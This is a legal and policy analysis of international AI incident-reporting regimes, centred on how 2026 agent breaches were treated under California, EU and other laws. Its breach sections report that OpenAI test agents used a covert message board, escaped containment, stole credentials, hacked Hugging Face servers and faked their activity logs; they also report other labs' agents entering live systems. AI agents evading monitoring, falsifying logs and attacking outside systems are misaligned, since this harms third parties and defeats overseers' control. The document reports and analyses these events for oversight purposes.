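Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample to have passed binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Its law, in force since January 2026, uses a training-compute threshold, as the EU and California do, but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The reporting provision is in separate, voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which give the model's developer no role. Under these guidelines, a company should tell its supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen. This provision is broader than most of SB 53's categories because it allows reporting before any harm occurs, but companies face no penalty for not reporting.

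The Japanese government tests models by agreement with their developers. Companies that sell it generative AI must complete testing checklists, and public bodies must report AI incidents to another part of the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, counting binding laws underestimates the government's influence, though a single interview is weak evidence for this.

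India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU. Guidance from CERT-In, its computer emergency response team, includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report within six hours. The guidance extends an existing system for reporting cyber incidents, so it applies to AI developers only if that system already covers them. India also plans a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without threat of a penalty. The planners hope that this will lead companies to disclose more, whereas the EU and California take the opposite approach.

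The United Kingdom is influential mainly because of AISI's testing, but the institute has no statutory mandate and cannot order changes to a model whose test results are alarming. Schwab and colleagues recorded 44 British provisions across their four subjects, one of the highest totals. Only two of these cover incident reporting, and the one that addresses developers is a non-binding evaluation template.

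British financial regulators have more leverage, though over different companies. In 2026 they issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. It has no statutory force, but supervisors will probably question a bank that ignores it. The statement may improve the defences of potential victims without placing any duty on model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since they are not banks.

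Britain is typical of the sample in that the body that tests AI has no authority to act on its findings. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has that authority.

### When an incident should cross a border

The agent, its developer and its victims can all be in different countries, so a report to one government may be most useful to another. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary.

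The table applies the criteria to the credentials theft, supposing that the developer is in California and the accounting firm in Germany.

| Criterion | Question | Credentials theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did the AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Disputed |
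| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Not on its own |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Some harm, probably not severe |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require international coordination? | Probably, since the German firm must cancel the passwords |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably not |
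| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that affects other systems? | Possibly, if other customers use the same agent |

The likely outcome is an alert, but it would be immediate escalation if the developer had lost control of the agent. Loss of control is also the disputed phrase in California's law. Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. One of them, "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent", ended as an alert, so they apparently do not treat every disobedient agent as out of control. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI triggered immediate escalation.

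SB 53 leaves open how to count repeated events, and the fourth criterion helps with this. If 40 copies of the agent rob 40 firms in ten countries, officials can assess the thefts as a single cluster, and the combined harm may be severe enough to escalate. EU rules on digital resilience already require financial firms to group related incidents this way. The third criterion has a precedent in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

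Five of the ten test incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no response. The researchers chose the incidents and designed the criteria themselves, so the exercise is better at exposing weak points than at showing how often officials would decide correctly. One weak point was harm that accumulates slowly, such as psychological damage to many users, which has no clear start and may never look severe in any single case. Cyber incidents are easier to handle because a break-in usually has an identifiable time and place.

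### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They also established a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments' statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. The main difference is that the US statement uses the term "SI incidents", for super intelligence, while the Chinese statement uses "AI incidents".

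Neither term defines when an official should use the US-China channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. If an American AI agent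 stole three passwords from a firm in Shanghai, Washington would need to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

By November the channel was still being set up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be significant because joint testing has so far mostly involved American allies.

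Triolo said that before the US and Chinese governments can agree on a threshold for notifying each other, each needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government has only voluntary guidance. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese network and hurt nobody, SB 53 would generally not require the developer to report it to California. The US government might learn of the break-in only if the developer volunteered the information or the Chinese government complained.

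A warning about a reportable incident, if sent through US authorities, could reach Beijing more than two weeks after the developer discovered the incident. If an agent's loss of control injures somebody in China, the developer has 15 days to tell California, unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California may then choose whether to share the report with federal agencies. From January 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline will shorten the wait for the first report, but passing it on will still be discretionary.

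### Sharing among institutes and companies

AI institutes already exchange information about tests. Their international network published areas of agreement on automated evaluations in February 2026, and the British and American institutes have shared results on particular models. These exchanges could help one country understand an incident reported by another, for example by showing whether a model could carry out an attack without human help. But agreeing on testing methods does not oblige institutes to pass on incident reports, and those that depend on developers' cooperation may be reluctant to disclose information they received in confidence.

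A member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that discovers a new way to bypass safeguards can warn other members quickly because it does not first have to decide whether the discovery meets a legal definition. The other members can then check their own models before an attacker reaches them. However, these warnings do not automatically reach regulators, victims or developers outside the association, and a company may hesitate to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure.

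The World Internet Conference recommends connecting these separate systems with common reporting fields, specialist contact points in each country, agreed deadlines and joint exercises. It suggests building on an OECD reporting framework, which proposes compatible fields but lets countries adapt them to their own policies. Common fields would make a German report easier to use in South Korea, but they would not help if the law in the developer's country did not require a report.

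### Practices ahead of law, or agreement among a few

One interpretation is that practices spread first and law follows. Developers in the United States and China have promised to test models before release, Californian and European rules now contain similar steps, and the Shanghai framework uses capability thresholds much as Western companies do. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become common standards and market expectations. On this view, the shortage of statutes reflects slow legislatures more than developers' practices.

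Developers have a plausible economic reason to apply European safety measures in other markets. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer would usually rather sell the same model everywhere than build a safer version for Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it will in effect apply them in other markets too. They also cite the opposite argument, that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and others the minimum.

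Each argument seems right about a different practice. If OpenAI runs a cyber evaluation to satisfy the Code, customers in Canada benefit from any resulting improvement to the model without Canada passing a law. Incident reports, however, don't automatically reach other governments. OpenAI can send one to the AI Office without sending a copy to the Canadian government, and the EU's confidentiality rules limit what outsiders will learn from it.

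The other interpretation is that agreement is concentrated in a few jurisdictions and firms, and the evidence on incident reporting favours it. Half of Schwab and colleagues' sample has no incident-reporting duty of its own, and only a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference's sample have relatively stable arrangements. The two studies use different methods, but their samples overlap, so their results are not fully independent.

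Concentration matters less for testing, because only a few companies train frontier models. Rules in California and the EU can reach many of them, and voluntary commitments cover several others, though a company can easily abandon a voluntary practice, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Incidents, by contrast, can happen wherever an agent has an internet connection. A Californian developer's agent could attack a hospital in Peru, which has no specific AI rule requiring the developer to tell the Peruvian government.

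## How the 2026 agent breaches were treated under each law

AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and no injuries have come to light. Reporting laws are least clear about cases like these. OpenAI told the European Commission about the best-documented breach, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A Californian official concluded that the same breach fell below his state's reporting threshold. By late 2026, no authority had announced a finding that OpenAI or any other developer had broken a reporting duty.

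### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It meant to keep many of the agents in these runs offline and unable to communicate, but it gave them access to an internal service for downloading software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used that service as a message board and a route to the internet.

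OpenAI had several early warnings. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the agents' test could continue. Heavy agent traffic crashed the service on 4 July, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage didn't yet understand the message board's significance, according to OpenAI's technical report.

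By the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test of 898 tasks, with some of their safeguards switched off. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might be hosting the solutions. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

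Most of the agents already had the answer to their task, but had concluded from the test's public documentation that they also had to show they had found it by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found one another on the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's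 safeguards or how well the company had investigated. They therefore provide good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew and when. This gap matters because reporting deadlines run from discovery.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face and made this public on 21 July.

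### Other breaches

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. They got in through weak passwords or services that required no login, not through newly discovered flaws.

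AISI had similar trouble in its live-internet tests, where it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Two more OpenAI incidents occurred in May but became public only in September. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. In the other incident, agents took over a German-language website and used it as a discussion forum.

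An OpenAI agent also breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. It also reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Meta has disclosed unauthorised access by its agents too.

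| Incident | Who learned of it, and when | Did the developer acknowledge a legal duty to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face on 20 July; European Commission before the public announcement on 21 July; law enforcement, date unknown | Not publicly, though it notified the AI Office |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | European Commission before the public announcement on 30 July | Not publicly |
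| Live-internet tests (AISI) | The public, through AISI's own account in 2026 | No UK statute applied |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | The public in September, through outside researchers; no formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | No |
| German website (OpenAI) | The public in September, through Reuters; no report to the AI Office, according to Euractiv | No |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Australian government, a month after OpenAI discovered the breach | It apologised for the delay, which is not the same thing |
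| Three companies (Google) | The public, nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked | Not publicly |

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report about the German website incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes on a consultancy's blog that it did and that the Commission confirmed this. Euractiv, which spoke to the Commission directly, reported ten days later that OpenAI had not. Euractiv is probably right, and Hennis may have mistaken the Commission's remarks about the Hugging Face report for remarks about the German website.

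### California's threshold

If the Hugging Face breach was a critical safety incident under SB 53, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm, and the breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The only remaining category is deception of the developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July analysis by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), found every part of that category uncertain.

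The legal test required the agents to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought there was a case for this because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but at the time nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. According to Mission Local, METR's findings, published on 26 August, showed that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs for monitoring, the case for deception is considerably stronger than it looked when Snow testified.

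OpenAI could try to rely on SB 53's exception for evaluations, but that exception covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that it applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exception too broadly when it reported in July that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

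The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider copied code and stolen credentials far from mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, and they note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises its potential for harm. An official who wanted a report could cite OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot", evidence that agents can now evade technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But that description concerns what agents can do in general, and the statute's condition is about what this particular deception demonstrated.

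Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible and may well be correct, but he reached it before some of the relevant facts were public. Arnold and Llerena object that such a rule is circular, because an official may need the details of an incident to tell whether the developer had to report it, and the report was supposed to provide those details.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the statute fairly but is a weak answer in this case, because hundreds of agents had escaped a leading developer's controls and attacked another company, which few people who worry about frontier AI would call an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

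Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. The reports are confidential, so the public can't easily check whether companies are complying. If the office has received no reports, companies may have failed to report incidents, or they may have had none that the law required them to report.

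Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though he didn't consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Nobody can test this claim, and Wiener, who was running for Congress, had reasons to make it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the vetoed bill could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent losses of control. An auditor might have asked about the message board in May, but an annual audit could equally have taken place in March, before the board existed.

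The New York and Illinois laws would probably have led to the same result as California's if they had been in force. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three states share. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, but it applies only to reportable incidents.

Fischer and Presta also found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The Hugging Face breach would have counted as a control incident under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, but that guidance appeared three months after the breach. OpenAI says it communicated with law enforcement.

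### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable in the EU?

Officials told reporters on 31 July that the Commission had learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches before the public did, according to The Indian Express. A Commission spokesperson had confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, it met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

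OpenAI may have reported the breach because it thought the AI Act required it to, or simply because reporting was prudent. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the breach, yet they link to Bastians and Herbosch's article in support.

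Part of the disagreement arises because the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI *systems* but places the duty to report on providers of *models*. OpenAI could argue that it was testing bare models and had not yet built a product around them. But the attackers were models connected to tools and computers on which they could run commands, and that combination looks like a system in any ordinary sense. OpenAI had also assembled the combination itself, so it was not another company's product that had gone wrong. The distinction between systems and models therefore probably favours reporting.

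The research exemption is a much better argument for OpenAI. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, argue that this exemption puts the tests outside the Act's scope.

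An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view, reported in its October article *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* relayed that, according to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. No court has endorsed this interpretation.

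The text gives the Commission some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that this phrase means a trial deliberately run outside the laboratory, and that its agents escaped by accident. This is a persuasive reading of the words, but the result is awkward, because a developer that carefully planned a small public trial would have to follow the Act, while one whose poor containment let its agents attack strangers would not.

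OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol complicates its defence. Agents running on Sol also took part in the breach, reproducing one of the exploits and copying private evaluation data into a public dataset. Arnold and Llerena distinguish Sol from the "unreleased" model. If OpenAI already offered Sol in the EU, it would have more difficulty invoking the exemption for models that have not reached the market for Sol's part in the breach. The company might still argue that the version it tested, with safeguards switched off, was not the one it sold.

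It is also uncertain how much the breach affected the EU. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that the Commission later asked the companies whether the breach had affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests the Commission may not have had clear evidence of such effects.

Even if the Act applied, the harm may not have been serious enough. Nobody died, and there is no sign that critical infrastructure failed. Serious harm to property is possible but doubtful. Draft Commission guidance on high-risk systems, which fall under a different part of the Act, says officials should consider how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to a summary by Taylor Wessing (2025). By analogy, copying code and forcing a company to replace its passwords would usually fall short, because the company still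 has its code and can repair its systems.

The item on fundamental rights might help the Commission more. Agents used Hugging Face users' login credentials and gained access to some internal data. If either included personal data, the breach may have infringed EU data-protection law. But OpenAI has disclosed only that the agents obtained "limited" internal data, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data.

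With no personal data involved, the case for a duty to report rests mainly on the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face intrusion easily fits that category, since agents gained administrator-level access to live systems. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. If a court held that the Code cannot add to the four harms in the Act, the intrusion would probably not have been reportable.

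Causation is the easiest part for the Commission to show, since an indirect and reasonably likely link is enough. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents' activity was likely related to the Hugging Face compromise, and later traced the attack step by step. Other people's mistakes also contributed, including the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's software, but the link can still count as indirect causation.

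The most important arguments are about testing and harm, and a duty to report exists only if the Commission wins both. The case for a duty is therefore plausible but uncertain. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't prove that it had a duty to, because under the Code a company that is unsure whether it must report can do so without admitting wrongdoing.

### Incidents that OpenAI did not formally report

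OpenAI's silence about RubyGems and the German website suggests, as Euractiv inferred, that the company reads the reporting duty narrowly. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. The spokesperson did not announce a breach of the Act.

On the published facts, neither incident clearly had to be reported. Hennis compared the incident involving the German website, a dormant wiki, with the four harms in the Act and found that it fitted none of them well. The RubyGems case depends on whether the agents tried to exploit a flaw. If they did and failed, it was at most a near miss, which the Act's definition leaves out.

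Hennis points out that, under the Code, near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update the report on its model. An attempted attack on RubyGems could therefore be relevant to OpenAI's risk assessment even if it didn't require a separate incident report. The Code also suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. Such monitoring could have revealed the German website sooner, although Hennis notes that it was unclear whether OpenAI was doing this.

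In tests like those at AISI and Google's outside laboratory, the tester sees the agent's behaviour first, but EU law places the reporting duty on the model's provider. The provider can't report an incident until somebody tells it what happened.

The Australian case shows why early reports need not be complete. OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Under the European Code, an unfinished investigation would not have excused a late first report.

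### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The table relates each to an event from 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | Why it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An attempted attack on RubyGems would be reportable even if it failed |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not rely on the fact that its agents were taking a test |
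| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | METR would not have needed to accept OpenAI's limits on its inquiry |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions to its developer | Hugging Face knew about the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could check an agent's account against other evidence if it faked its logs |
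| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI might have told Australia before finishing its investigation |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Somebody outside OpenAI could have examined the repairs of early July, which the agents got around almost immediately |

The recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use would probably have made the most difference in Europe, because it would have settled the dispute over escaped test models. It would have done little by itself in California, where the main obstacle was the lack of harm. California would also need something like the near-miss rule.

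Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much an incident could teach the government or the public. Unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in a dangerous field and security failures would all count. They would require reports of stolen models and losses of control even if nobody was hurt. Because this test is vague, they want an agency to have limited power to define the details by regulation and to change them as the technology develops. The agency could, for example, stop requiring reports of a type of escape once developers understood it well.

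Arnold and Llerena also want more informative reports than California requires. After the Hugging Face breach, experts asked how strong the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, and how long OpenAI took to detect and contain them. Because all such questions can't be listed in advance, Arnold and Llerena would give officials powers to investigate after an incident.

METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes. The Decoder reports that the investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner, and METR's own six days at OpenAI were closer to that.

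Fischer and Presta stress that, for now, companies largely decide for themselves what to report, when and how. On 16 September, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This could help with delays like the one in Australia, but OpenAI can revise the framework whenever it likes and would still decide which incidents are serious. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53.

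### Costs and objections

A broader duty could flood regulators with trivial reports, depending on how it defined a reportable event. In 2026, AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its 122 live-internet runs, while Anthropic found three incidents in more than 140,000 runs. At those rates, 100,000 runs would produce about 8,200 runs to report by AISI's count and about two incidents by Anthropic's. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet and counted individual unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic was looking for break-ins. But a near-miss rule that covered everything AISI counted would need a different process from the process for serious breaches.

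Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and urgent notices only for the most serious. A developer still containing an agent could send a one-line notice and provide the details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. These measures answer much of the objection, though Australia would not have learned from an anonymous total that an agent had entered its Medicare portal.

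Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. A leaked report on the Hugging Face breach could have exposed unknown flaws in another company's commercial software before that company fixed them, but a report that only one office sees helps few people. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because the federal government is usually better able to handle national security risks. They note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with other governments under suitable agreements. Officials could also wait until a flaw is fixed before sharing its details more widely.

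Companies may also worry about incriminating themselves. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That admission is useful to other developers, but a regulator or a lawyer suing the company could also quote it. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

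act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbour, which would limit penalties for a company that reported early and candidly. A safe harbour would have to be narrow, or a careless developer could avoid punishment for a preventable breach by reporting it promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals make conflicting design choices and pursue different policy goals. A safe harbour is a good example, because it would encourage companies to tell regulators more but limit regulators' power to punish them.

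Criminal risk in the United States currently looks small. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted unprompted. A company might still fear civil claims or regulatory fines.

Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident create a similar incentive. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing old evaluation runs, and it might have had nothing to report if it had not looked.

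## What legal force a common standard has

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office depends partly on how much legal weight the EU's Code of Practice carries. A standard can gain legal force if a statute refers to it or a company publicly promises to follow it, but it doesn't become law simply because many companies follow it. A court may also use a standard as evidence of how a careful company behaves.

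### The EU's Code and harmonised standards

Article 55 of the AI Act describes in broad terms the duties of companies with the most capable models. For example, they must evaluate a model with protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't define a suitable cyber range or token budget. Codes of practice and harmonised standards can both supply these details, but their legal effects differ.

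Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Following a code supports the provider's case but is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the current Code expressly states.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives every provider that follows it a presumption of conformity. The authorities must treat the provider as complying with the duties the standard covers, unless the evidence shows otherwise.

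Suppose a document calls for ten attempts at a cyber range, each with 100 million tokens. A provider runs these tests, finds nothing alarming and releases the model, which later proves very capable at hacking. If the document is a harmonised standard, the Commission presumes that the testing was adequate and needs evidence to overturn that presumption. If it is a code of practice, the provider has a good argument but no presumption in its favour. Either way, the document would not help the provider in a dispute about late incident reports, because it covers only testing.

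Frontier developers probably can't use the presumption yet. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, not for general-purpose models. The bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline even for the high-risk standards. The Code will therefore probably remain the main detailed guide to Article 55 for some time.

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but must show by other means that it fulfils them. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests that non-signatories do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the Code's. For instance, if Meta allowed itself seven days to report a serious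 cybersecurity breach instead of the Code's five, it might have to explain why seven days was still "without undue delay".

The Code also affects companies that rejected it. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they meet their legal obligations.

Only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. A company can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National courts can also ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. Until the EU's courts rule on whether the Act covers escaped test models, the Commission's view that it does is only the regulator's interpretation, though companies have good reason to take it seriously.

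A harmonised standard can be part of EU law without settling a claim under national law. James Elliott Construction built a Dublin youth centre using crushed rock that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the harmonised standard for such rock was part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. It also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the rock was fit for purpose under Irish sales law. By analogy, a developer that followed a harmonised standard for frontier models could have a strong defence against the AI Office and still lose a lawsuit brought by a victim.

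### California's two routes

California's SB 53 gives legal force to the safety framework that a large developer writes for itself. If the framework promises that staff will check an agent's containment before restarting the agent, and they skip the check, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, even though the statute doesn't mention containment.

Outside standards can become binding in the same way. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The legal effect depends on the company's wording. "We will follow NIST's ten practices" is a promise that a court can test, but "NIST's practices will inform our approach" commits the company to very little. OpenAI used the looser wording when it said, according to CIO Dive, that national and international risk management standards would inform its framework.

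Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement may depend on employees. Kodama and Chen explain that California law protects workers in the state from retaliation for telling a government agency that their employer has violated its published safety policy, if they have reasonable cause to believe it.

California's other route is an equivalence clause, which lets a company satisfy one government's rule by following another's. Under the statutory text on CounselStack, the clause applies only to incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to follow one of these designated texts must first declare this to the office.

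Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, and California designated that law. A developer that had opted in and reported after 60 hours would comply with both federal and California law by filing one report, because California can designate a federal law that doesn't require developers to send the state a copy. If the developer took 100 hours, it would break both federal and California law, even though California's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

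Because the clause covers guidance, California could also make a voluntary federal document binding on developers that opt in. It is doubtful that the October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA would qualify. They cover more kinds of event than SB 53 does, but they set no fixed deadline for telling the government, so they are hard to call equivalent to SB 53's 15-day rule. If the federal government later weakened a designated document so that it no longer met the conditions, the office would have to revoke the designation.

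### Reasonable care and misleading promises

A company may be liable for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care causes damage. Courts often look at common practice to decide what reasonable care requires, but they aren't bound by it. In the classic American example, the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

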